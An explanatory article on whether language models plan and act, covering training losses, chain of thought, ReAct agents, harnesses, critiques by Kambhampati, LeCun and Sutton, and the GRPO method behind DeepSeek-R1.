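# Whether language models can plan and act: reasoning and agentic capabilities

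## What it means for a language model to learn, reason, plan and act

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and work through problems in several steps. Developers have also connected models to search engines, file systems and command lines. This turns a model into an agent that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and repair software.

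Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to planning and acting, and about how far to rely on it. Part of the disagreement is over what words mean, mainly "learn", "reason", "plan" and "act".

### Four words, defined by function

Computer scientists studied planning and acting for decades before language models existed, and their definitions carry over fairly well. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, treat acting, planning and learning as functions that an artificial actor needs, whether the actor is a robot or a program that provides a service on the web. Planning, for them, means choosing and organising actions that can achieve a goal. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a set of lecture slides for the same book, breaks planning down into prediction and search. The prediction comes from a model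 of the actions, which Nau writes as

s′ = γ(s, a)

where s is the present state of the world, a is an action and s′ is the state that the action would produce. The search runs through possible actions, and the states they would lead to, until it finds a sequence that ends at the goal. That sequence is a plan. Whatever inside a system plays the part of γ, so that the system can predict what its actions will bring about, is a world model.

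A list of sensible steps is therefore not enough to show planning. A cook who follows a printed recipe carries out somebody else's plan. The steps count as the cook's own plan only if the cook chose them for their expected results. The two cases can look identical from the outside, which is much of the reason it is hard to tell whether language models plan.

Acting means changing something outside the system and responding to what follows. When engineers have made the surroundings predictable, acting is just carrying out a plan, as in Nau's example of a warehouse where robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor to the right shelves. Usually acting involves more than that. In an experiment Nau describes, a New Caledonian crow tried to get a bucket of food out of a vertical pipe with a piece of wire, failed, then bent the wire into a hook and succeeded. The crow did more than carry out a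 plan because it changed its method after failing.

Reasoning means deriving a new conclusion from information one already has, through intermediate steps. It need not involve any action, as in long division.

Learning means changing with experience in a way that affects later behaviour, and a language model can do this in two very different ways. Training makes lasting changes to the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. A model can also adapt to the text in front of it without any change to its weights, for instance by picking up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that what a model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. An agent that has spent an afternoon exploring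 a company's code starts the next session with none of that knowledge, unless something outside the model stored it.

All four definitions describe what a system does, and none requires it to be conscious. Nau likewise says that deliberation need not imply consciousness. A satellite navigation system, for example, plans a route in this sense. The evidence on whether language models can plan does not depend on whether they are conscious.

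### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

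Training needs a measure of how wrong such a prediction is. The usual one, which Jurafsky and Martin derive from a more general quantity called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

loss at position t = −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here w₁ to wₜ are the tokens so far and wₜ₊₁ is the true next one. If the training text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53, because the network had thought "that" unlikely. A network that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Over a passage with T predictions, training takes the average,

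L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that would have lowered it. Suppose the text runs on from "all" to "the", and the network gave "the" a probability of 0.77 at that point. The second loss is about 0.26, and the average over the two predictions is 0.54.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats this adjustment over a huge quantity of text. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The network may still learn something about truth, goals and consequences, even though the formula doesn't refer to them. Knowing some arithmetic helps it predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", and knowing some English literature helps after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". How much of the world a network must represent to predict text about it is an open question, and much of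 the dispute over planning stems from it.

To produce text, the software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Developers control this variation with a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the software converts them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the toy example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. In pretraining the network always receives the correct preceding text, but during generation it builds on its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

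### From continuing text to written reasoning

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and a plausible continuation of a request may not answer it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a user asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct this behavior with further training, first on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one.

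Reasoning in words began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few solved problems in the prompt and included the intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought, as well as the answers. In a problem that Jurafsky and Martin use, somebody buys two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 slices each, and the question is how many slices they eat if they finish everything. A plain example would give only the answer, 48, while a chain-of-thought example first works out that the large pizzas make 32 slices and the small ones 16. A model that has such examples in its context tends to write out its own steps for the next problem. With eight of them, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of school-level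 word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had special training for the task and a separate checker for its answers. Nye and colleagues had earlier used a similar method, "scratchpads", to get models to write down intermediate computations, mostly for programs, according to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

The steps help for a mechanical reason. Everything the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. To print "48" straight after the question, the network has to complete the whole sum inside a single prediction. Once "32" and "16" are on the page, only an easy addition remains. (How much a network can work out without writing anything down is a harder matter.)

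Current models no longer need the examples, because they have been trained to write out their reasoning. The main method is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics or code with a test suite, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For the pizza problem, the program checks whether the final number is 48. The result is a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which developers call a reasoning model. Such models also do better when they spend more computation on an answer, through a longer chain or several attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, calls this inference-time scaling.

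After pretraining, which favours text that resembles what people wrote, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards favours whatever gets the right result. This change of target matters more to the argument than the longer output does, because an argument against planning based only on the pretraining formula leaves out the reinforcement learning stage.

### Tool calls and the ReAct loop

A model on its own can only output text, so it can act only if some of that text has effects. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a program and its inputs, such as a request to run a command or search the web. Software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, recognises the request, runs the program and adds the result to the model's context. Jurafsky and Martin stress that little changes inside the model, since the possible actions are added to the possible tokens and the network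 predicts them in the same way.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was an early and influential version of this arrangement. An ordinary agent has a set of actions A that affect its environment. *ReAct* expands this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", is added to the context and so affects what the model writes next, but it doesn't change the environment or return an observation. The agent repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation. In one run, the model is asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was made for. The model writes that it should look up the Apple Remote, searches, and finds that the program was called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails but returns similar titles, so the model searches for "Front Row (software)" and finds the answer, the function keys of a keyboard.

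Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, express the same structure as a product of two probabilities:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z)

The agent first produces reasoning z from the history h of everything so far, then produces an action a that depends on both h and z. In a ReAct agent, one network generates both the reasoning and the action, token by token.

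To test whether the thoughts in ReAct improve performance, Yao and colleagues removed them. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of games, the worst in 48%, and the best prompt with actions alone in 45%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 40% with thoughts and 30% without, against about 60% for human experts. Results were more mixed on questions that require facts from Wikipedia. ReAct was more accurate than chain of thought at checking claims (60.9% to 56.3%) but slightly less accurate on questions that combine several articles (27.4% to 29.4%). In a sample of failures that the researchers sorted by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of those from chain of thought and none of those from ReAct. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures,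 against 16% for chain of thought. A frequent error in ReAct was to repeat the same thoughts and actions in a loop.

A later study, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputes this explanation. It reports that the performance came from the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Small changes, such as swapping in synonyms, upset the results. The criticism has some merit, since Yao and colleagues drew their ALFWorld examples from the same type of task as the test. But similarity cannot fully explain the difference they found, because the prompts without thoughts used the same example runs with the thoughts removed. Both studies also concern models that took the loop from a handful of examples. Developers have since begun to train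 models by reinforcement learning on runs of many steps with tools, as Liu and colleagues describe, so fragile examples are less of a worry now. The underlying suspicion that a model matches its task to a solved case instead of planning is harder to dismiss.

### What the harness supplies

Present-day products use recognisably the same loop as in 2022, with a good deal of engineering around it. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how the Codex harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. Each new prompt therefore begins with the exact text of the previous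 one. Codex also gives the model a tool for updating a plan of the task, although the recorded plan does not show how the model arrived at it.

That growing prompt is the agent's working memory, and it is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. An agent may make hundreds of calls on one request and run out of room. The harness then compacts the history, replacing older material with something shorter. Anthropic's developer guide *agent loop* warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost this way, and advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. The harness also enforces permissions. When it refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as if it were the tool's result, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not go on.

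Some products called agents leave much less to the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model and tool calls beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs the sequence as it goes. The programmer does most of the planning in a workflow, so its success is weak evidence that the model can plan.

### A failing test, step by step

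Anthropic's guide illustrates the loop with a short example in which Claude repairs a program's login code. Claude runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, makes an edit, reruns the tests and reports that all three pass. Real repairs often go less smoothly. Suppose a program has twelve tests, one of them fails, and the agent's first idea is wrong.

| Step | The model's output | The harness's part | Function |
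|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to run the tests | Runs them and returns the result: the program rejects a fresh login as expired | Acting, to gather information |
| 2 | A call to read the login code and its tests | Returns the text of both files | Acting, to gather information |
| 3 | A note that expiry times are in seconds and the clock is in milliseconds, so every fresh login looks expired | None | Reasoning |
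| 4 | A proposal to multiply the expiry time by 1,000 in the function that checks it, after which the test should pass | None | Planning |
| 5 | A call to edit that function | Checks permission and changes the file | Acting |
| 6 | A call to rerun the tests | Returns the result: the fresh login works, but another test now fails because renewed logins never expire | Acting |
| 7 | A note that renewed logins already store milliseconds, so the edit pushed their expiry far into the future | None | Reasoning |
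| 8 | A new proposal: undo the edit, and convert seconds to milliseconds where the program creates a fresh login | None | Planning |
| 9 | Calls to make both changes and rerun the tests | Changes the files and returns the result: all twelve pass | Acting |
| 10 | A short report with no tool call | Ends the loop | None of the four |

The model produces every entry in the second column by next-token prediction. "Reasoning" and "planning" describe what a stretch of this text does in the run, so the same text can be both predicted and part of reasoning or planning.

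"Acting" is the easiest label to defend, because the file changes on the disk and what the model writes at steps 7 and 8 depends on an error message that did not exist until step 6. "Planning" is harder to defend. At step 4 the model may have used an internal representation of how the program would behave after the edit, which would be a small world model. Or its training text may have contained many fixes for mix-ups between seconds and milliseconds, and the proposal followed the usual pattern. The model's output would be the same either way, so telling the two apart takes an experiment, such as altering the problem so that the usual pattern gives the wrong answer, or looking inside the network.

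The model learns nothing lasting. Its weights are the same at step 10 as at step 1, and its discovery about renewed logins is stored only in the context.

The run also depended on things the model did not provide. The harness executed the commands, kept the record and controlled which edits were allowed. It could also have ended the work early. In Anthropic's original run, a cap of two turns would have stopped Claude before the edit. Most importantly, the tests provided outside feedback on the agent's work. Without step 6, the agent might well have reported success and left a program whose renewed logins never expired. Anthropic considers such checks against the environment crucial at each step and warns that errors may compound when an agent works on its own. An agent's score therefore measures the model, the harness and the source of feedback together.

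### Three views and the questions that divide them

Accounts of what such runs amount to fall into three broad views:

- Prediction is not planning: a language model reproduces the form of plans found in its training text, and does not itself work out what actions will bring about.
- Trained models already plan and act: whatever pretraining alone produces, further training has yielded systems that choose actions by their likely results and adjust when the results differ.
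- Agents are capable but not dependable: they can complete difficult tasks of many steps, but too inconsistently for people to hand over work without checking it.

A person can hold the last view together with either of the others, since it concerns how consistently agents perform and leaves open how they do it. The views part on these questions:

- Can language models solve formal planning problems, where a program can check every step of the plan?
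- Does the written chain of thought do the planning, or does hidden computation inside the network do it?
- Can agents work out an unfamiliar environment, one for which their training text offers no ready pattern?
- How long a task can agents complete?
- Do small errors add up over a long task, or do agents notice and repair them?
- Do results on tests carry over to real work?

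## The view that predicting text is not planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have made the best-known arguments that language models do not plan. People often quote them together because all three doubt that more text and bigger models will be enough, but they disagree about what is missing. Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, thinks a language model cannot tell a working plan from a broken one. LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks it has no world model in which to try out actions. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks it has no goal in the world and stops learning once people start to use it. An engineer could solve one of these problems without solving the other two.

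### Kambhampati: plausible plans and no way to check them

A language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this that a model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, because some questions take far more work than others. The paper argues that the model does approximate retrieval instead, producing something close to the plans in its training text and adapting it to the request. The argument from time is weaker now, since a reasoning model can spend more tokens on a harder problem. The retrieval claim has held up better, partly because researchers can test it.

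In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati discusses the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear it had to work out an answer, but candidates now have probably read one, so a good reply reveals little about their reasoning. He proposes testing models by renaming the actions and objects in a planning problem while leaving its structure unchanged. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which searches a formal description of the actions, but GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and at most 4% of the renamed ones.

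Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the plans chatbots write, for a wedding for example, contain real knowledge. But knowing the usual steps is easier than fitting them together when they interfere with each other. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Moving C to the table and then A onto B achieves half of the goal but prevents the other half, because B can't be moved onto C while A is on top of it. The right order is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. People using a chatbot's wedding plan sort out such clashes as they go, often without noticing that they have done part of the planning themselves.

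Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that the model could catch the clash by reviewing its own work. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, but they argue that this doesn't matter for a system that retrieves its answers. They tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Its results got worse when it reviewed its own attempts, because it failed to recognise correct colourings that it had found by luck and moved on to wrong ones.

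Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, keeps the model as a source of guesses and leaves the checking to other programs:

1. A person states the problem, and the model may help to fill in missing details.
2. The model proposes a complete candidate plan.
3. Translators, which can also be language models, rewrite the candidate in the form that each checker needs.
4. The checkers, called critics, examine it. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and these may be language models too.
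5. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it.
6. If not, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

The objections in step 6 can be a bare rejection, a list of every fault or a suggested repair. In the block example, a critic would simulate the faulty plan, find that B cannot move at the third step because A is on top of it, and return that objection.

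Whether an accepted plan is correct depends only on the critics. A critic is sound if it never accepts a faulty plan. Because every plan must pass the critics to leave the loop, a sound set of critics lets no faulty plan out, however bad the guesses are. This holds only relative to the critics' description of the world. If the description omits a locked door, the critics will accept a plan that goes through that door.

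There is no such guarantee that the loop will find a plan. The critics mainly filter, so if the model never proposes a valid plan the loop will usually run until somebody stops it, and its failure does not show that no plan exists. Suppose that every round had the same independent chance q of producing a valid plan. Then n rounds would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one third, 15 rounds would succeed more than 99% of the time. Kambhampati and colleagues report 82% within 15 rounds on Blocksworld, the standard set of block-stacking problems, so the failures must cluster on problems that the model keeps getting wrong even after criticism. The figure was 70% on a set of delivery problems and only about 10% on Blocksworld with disguised names. The checker was just as good in the disguised version, but the model rarely proposed a correct plan.

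Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that when a classical planner can handle a problem, it can take orders of magnitude less computation than this loop. They see LLM-Modulo's advantage in problems that are hard to state formally. On a travel-planning test, the best existing prompting methods got GPT-3.5-Turbo to a 0.7% success rate, and ten rounds with automatic critics raised performance about sixfold.

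The obvious reply to Kambhampati is that agents can call checkers. In the login repair described earlier, the model proposed changes and the first one failed the test suite, which is essentially how LLM-Modulo works. Kambhampati and colleagues note that researchers in automated programming already worked this way, and they found that language models could write some of the critics for the travel problems. The argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that a model and its harness can plan together, but good reason to ask how reliable the checker is. Test suites are rarely sound in the strict sense, since a program can pass all twelve tests and still be wrong, and many tasks people want agents to do, such as preparing a negotiation, have no reliable checker at all. Kambhampati and colleagues also warn against confusing acting with planning, because a model that can invoke a tool may still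 have no course of action that leads to the goal.

Reasoning models are harder to reconcile with the original claim because a verifier checks their answers during training. According to the summary of a 2026 podcast interview with Kambhampati, listed on Audible as *Reasoning Models and Planning*, these models move the verifier from the time of use into training. The discussion assumes that they work on some problems, and covers when they fail and whether their training produces reasoning or retrieval from a larger stock of solved cases. This position is narrower than "LLMs can't plan", though Kambhampati still treats retrieval as a possible explanation. He returned to the role of verifiers in July 2026 in an invited talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*.

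In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) criticise both asking a model for a plan in one go and combining the model with a limited external search. They write that these methods don't guarantee finding a plan, or that a plan they find will be correct, and often use a lot of computation without doing better on new problems. They describe a shift towards having the model write a solver, an ordinary program for a whole family of problems. A person or another program can then check the solver once, instead of checking every plan a model guesses.

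### LeCun: no world in which to try things out

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, points out that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. The adolescent already knows enough physics to predict that the car would skid. LeCun attributes this knowledge to a world model, and thinks that humans and animals acquire most of their world models by watching, with very little trial and error.

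The 2022 paper sets out a vision and reports no finished system. In its design, a perception module turns the input from sensors into s[0], a compact description of the present situation, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model predicts where they would lead, one step at a time:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

A cost module gives each predicted state a number, low for good and high for bad, and adds up the numbers:

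F = C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor changes the proposed actions to lower F, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a sequence with a low F. Because all the modules are differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change in any action would alter F, and therefore which way to adjust that action. The system then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again from there.

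Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun's version learns the world model and the part of the cost that estimates future outcomes. The designer fixes the rest of the cost, which stands in for drives such as hunger and pain, so that training cannot change the system's basic aims for the worse.

Pred plays the same role as γ in Nau's definition of planning, but it works on an abstract description of the world. Predicting the next video frame pixel by pixel would waste computation on details that are mostly irrelevant to planning, such as every blade of grass in a field.

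Since planning like this is slow, LeCun adds a fast mode in which a policy goes straight from the situation to an action. The system can train the policy on the results of its own slow planning until a skill becomes a reflex. In these terms, a language model that writes its next action directly works in the fast mode, with reflexes borrowed from the people who wrote its training text. (LeCun has a further argument, that errors accumulate as a model generates token after token, which concerns long tasks.)

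Meta researchers, LeCun among them, tried out the idea on robots in 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict an encoding of the hidden parts, a list of numbers that captures their content, instead of the pixels. Then they froze this network and used less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to train a second one, which predicts the next encoding from the current one and the arm's movement. To set a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the movements a₁ to a_T that minimise

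E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where s is the position of the arm, z encodes what the camera sees now, P is the second network's prediction after T movements, and z_goal encodes the photograph. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The planner samples random sequences of movements, keeps the best, samples again around those, and after several rounds carries out the first movement.

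The researchers ran the system in two labs absent from its training data. It reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed a cup in 80% and a box in 65%. Neither rival method did better on any task. The percentages are rough because each task had ten trials per lab.

The system planned only a short way ahead. A single movement covered at most about 13 centimetres, and in the comparison with a video-generating world model the system planned only one movement ahead. People had already broken the pick-and-place task into stages by supplying two photographs besides the final goal, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system worked towards the three photographs in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps.

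*RoboJEPA* (October 2026) describes robots that get only the final photograph, so the planner must look further ahead. Success rose with the size of the model and generally fell as tasks became more complex. Even very small models had some success on all three tasks, whereas π0.5, a reference system that maps images and instructions to actions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place tests and 0% of tests of lifting an object. *Slot-JEPA* (October 2026) reports that V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's system, succeeded in 35.2% of its robot-arm tests. Replacing only the predictor raised this to 58.3%, and a design that represents the scene as separate objects reached 86.1%. A good part of the earlier weakness therefore came from how the world model was built, which is encouraging for LeCun's approach. None of these results comes near the planning he proposed in 2022, which works at several levels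 of abstraction and breaks a broad intention into smaller and smaller actions.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that AMI has disclosed little about its technology. Outsiders therefore have to judge the approach from research papers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported his choice of what to predict, but also showed that current models remain brittle.

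In July 2026 LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports that he said much the same in his September talk at a computer-vision conference, arguing that language and tokens alone will never get AI into the physical world.

One reply to LeCun is that a network may have to form a world model in order to predict text well. This is easiest to see in software, where much of the world consists of text. When a coding agent writes that a test should pass after a certain edit, it predicts the next state from an action, and it can then consider another edit and pick the better one. A written chain of thought can therefore follow LeCun's own cycle of proposing, predicting, scoring and revising. The login repair did not settle whether the prediction guides the choice, but experiments on agents that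 build models of unfamiliar games are relevant to that question. The reply is much weaker for a gripper that must close around the rim of a cup, because text is of little help there.

Kambhampati disagrees with LeCun here as well. According to the podcast summary, he considers world models built from video alone the wrong approach, because abstractions in language matter. The example is the pick and roll, a basketball move whose name lets two players agree on a coordinated plan in three words. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues also describe language models as a rich source of approximate world models. The model drafts a list of actions with their conditions and effects, people correct it, and a solver plans with the result. A language model can therefore help write a world model for another program to search, even if LeCun is right that it does not search one of its own.

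### Sutton: no goal, and no learning on the job

Sutton objects to where a language model's knowledge comes from. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, he says that the training text shows what a person did in some situation, whereas an agent needs to learn the results of its own actions. Patel suggests that a system would need a world model to imitate so much human writing. Sutton replies that the people it imitates have the world model, and that predicting what they would say is different from predicting what will happen.

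Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and a goal as what makes one action better than another. When Patel suggests that next-token prediction is the model's goal, Sutton answers, "That's not a goal," because a correct prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, some responses are more likely than others but none is right, so experience can't show the model that it responded wrongly. He adds that language models are never surprised in the relevant sense, because a model can guess what a user will say next but won't learn from the user saying something else. Patel objects that models do change course within a conversation, such as when they abandon a failing approach to a maths problem. Sutton doesn't accept this as the kind of adjustment he means.

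His alternative appears in a paper with his former student David Silver, known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a health assistant that follows one person for months or years through a continuous stream of data. Its reward would come from effects such as a lower resting heart rate or better sleep, not from experts grading its advice in advance. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would use a world model to predict how each would affect those measurements. Silver and Sutton favor rewarding effects because a system graded by experts cannot discover anything that the experts undervalue. They point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and that people got past such ideas by running experiments.

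Patel's best counterexample is mathematics. A model trained by reinforcement learning to solve olympiad problems seems to have the goal of solving them. Sutton partly agrees, saying that in mathematics models "can have a goal to find the proof", but he considers mathematics a special case. The consequences of a step in a proof follow from known rules, while an agent in the physical world has to find out the consequences of its actions.

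Sutton concedes more in his paper with Silver than in the interview. They treat AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, as a sign that the era of experience may have begun. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. They also mention coding systems that run their own code and observe what happens. A failed test is a consequence in the world, though a small and clear-cut one, and training that rewards a passing test gives the model a goal. On this account, language models trained by reinforcement learning have already begun the shift that Sutton wants, even though they began from what he told Patel was the wrong starting point. The paper seems closer to the truth on this point, since next-token prediction is the training target only during pretraining.

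Reinforcement learning before release does not address the other complaint, that models stop learning once they are released. Sutton made this complaint in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Asked about assistants that remember facts about their users, he answered, "Their weights never change." He and Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, argue that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand. A new employee has to learn what particular clients like and how a particular firm works, and no training set could include all of that. They do not expect artificially generated data to help much, because people would still have to decide which data to generate.

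Javed allows a partial exception. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, updates some of its models with data from the people who use them. But it pools the data of many users, so one person cannot teach a private copy something specific. Updating a model on one example at a time tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Oak Lab proposes to fix this by giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives, and by regularly adding units with random weights, so that the network keeps its capacity to learn. Javed says this would require training a new model from scratch. It is still a research plan, which Sutton hopes to have working in the next couple of years.

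Sutton's tone has softened a little. In the 2026 interview he calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he considers about a quarter of intelligence. He has not changed his mind about their abilities in the rest of intelligence.

How much it matters that a model's weights don't change as it works depends on the job. Planning a route requires no learning, and an agent that repairs a program in an afternoon can rely on its context. An agent that looked after the same clients for a year would have to rely on notes, and it is not yet known whether good notes can replace lasting changes to the weights.

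Sutton also says in the 2026 interview that nobody has yet built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he allows that there is probably a counterexample. V-JEPA 2 looks like one, but Javed limits the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, and Meta's robot does not clearly qualify because it predicts the result of one small movement after another. LeCun is meanwhile working on a problem close to Sutton's. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model that he and three colleagues designed to adjust after training, while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

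## The view that trained models already plan and act

Some researchers, many of them at the companies that build the models, think that current models already plan. This view is compatible with most of what Kambhampati, LeCun and Sutton say about next-token prediction. Its supporters cite the later training that rewards results and what agents have done since, above all in mathematics.

### How rewards for results change a predictor

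The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known account of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of G attempts at a question. DeepSeek used 16.
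2. A program gives each attempt a reward r, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm works out each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

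where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the pizza problem from earlier and answers 48, 40, 32 and 24. Only 48 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. With three right answers and one wrong, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage when the model rarely solves the problem. If all four attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

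To a first approximation, the adjustment in step 4 moves the weights in whatever direction increases

Σ Aᵢ log π(oᵢ | q)

where π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model gives to attempt oᵢ at question q. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum of the same terms that appear in the pretraining loss. Pretraining raises those terms for text that people wrote. GRPO works on text that the model wrote, and the advantage determines how strongly to push each attempt and in which direction.

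The full formula adds two brakes:

J = (1/G) Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·D_KL

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the correct pizza answer adds nothing more to J once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, which limits how far one lucky batch can move the model. DeepSeek set a much looser limit in the first stage of training R1, with ε at 10. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek kept β at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

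Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, including tokens that contributed nothing. This is crude, but it lets a late result change an early choice. If the model starts by squaring both sides of an equation and reaches a wrong answer three thousand tokens later, training makes that start less likely. Over many attempts, good opening moves appear in more successes than bad ones. Pretraining has no equivalent, because it only compares each prediction with the next token in the text.

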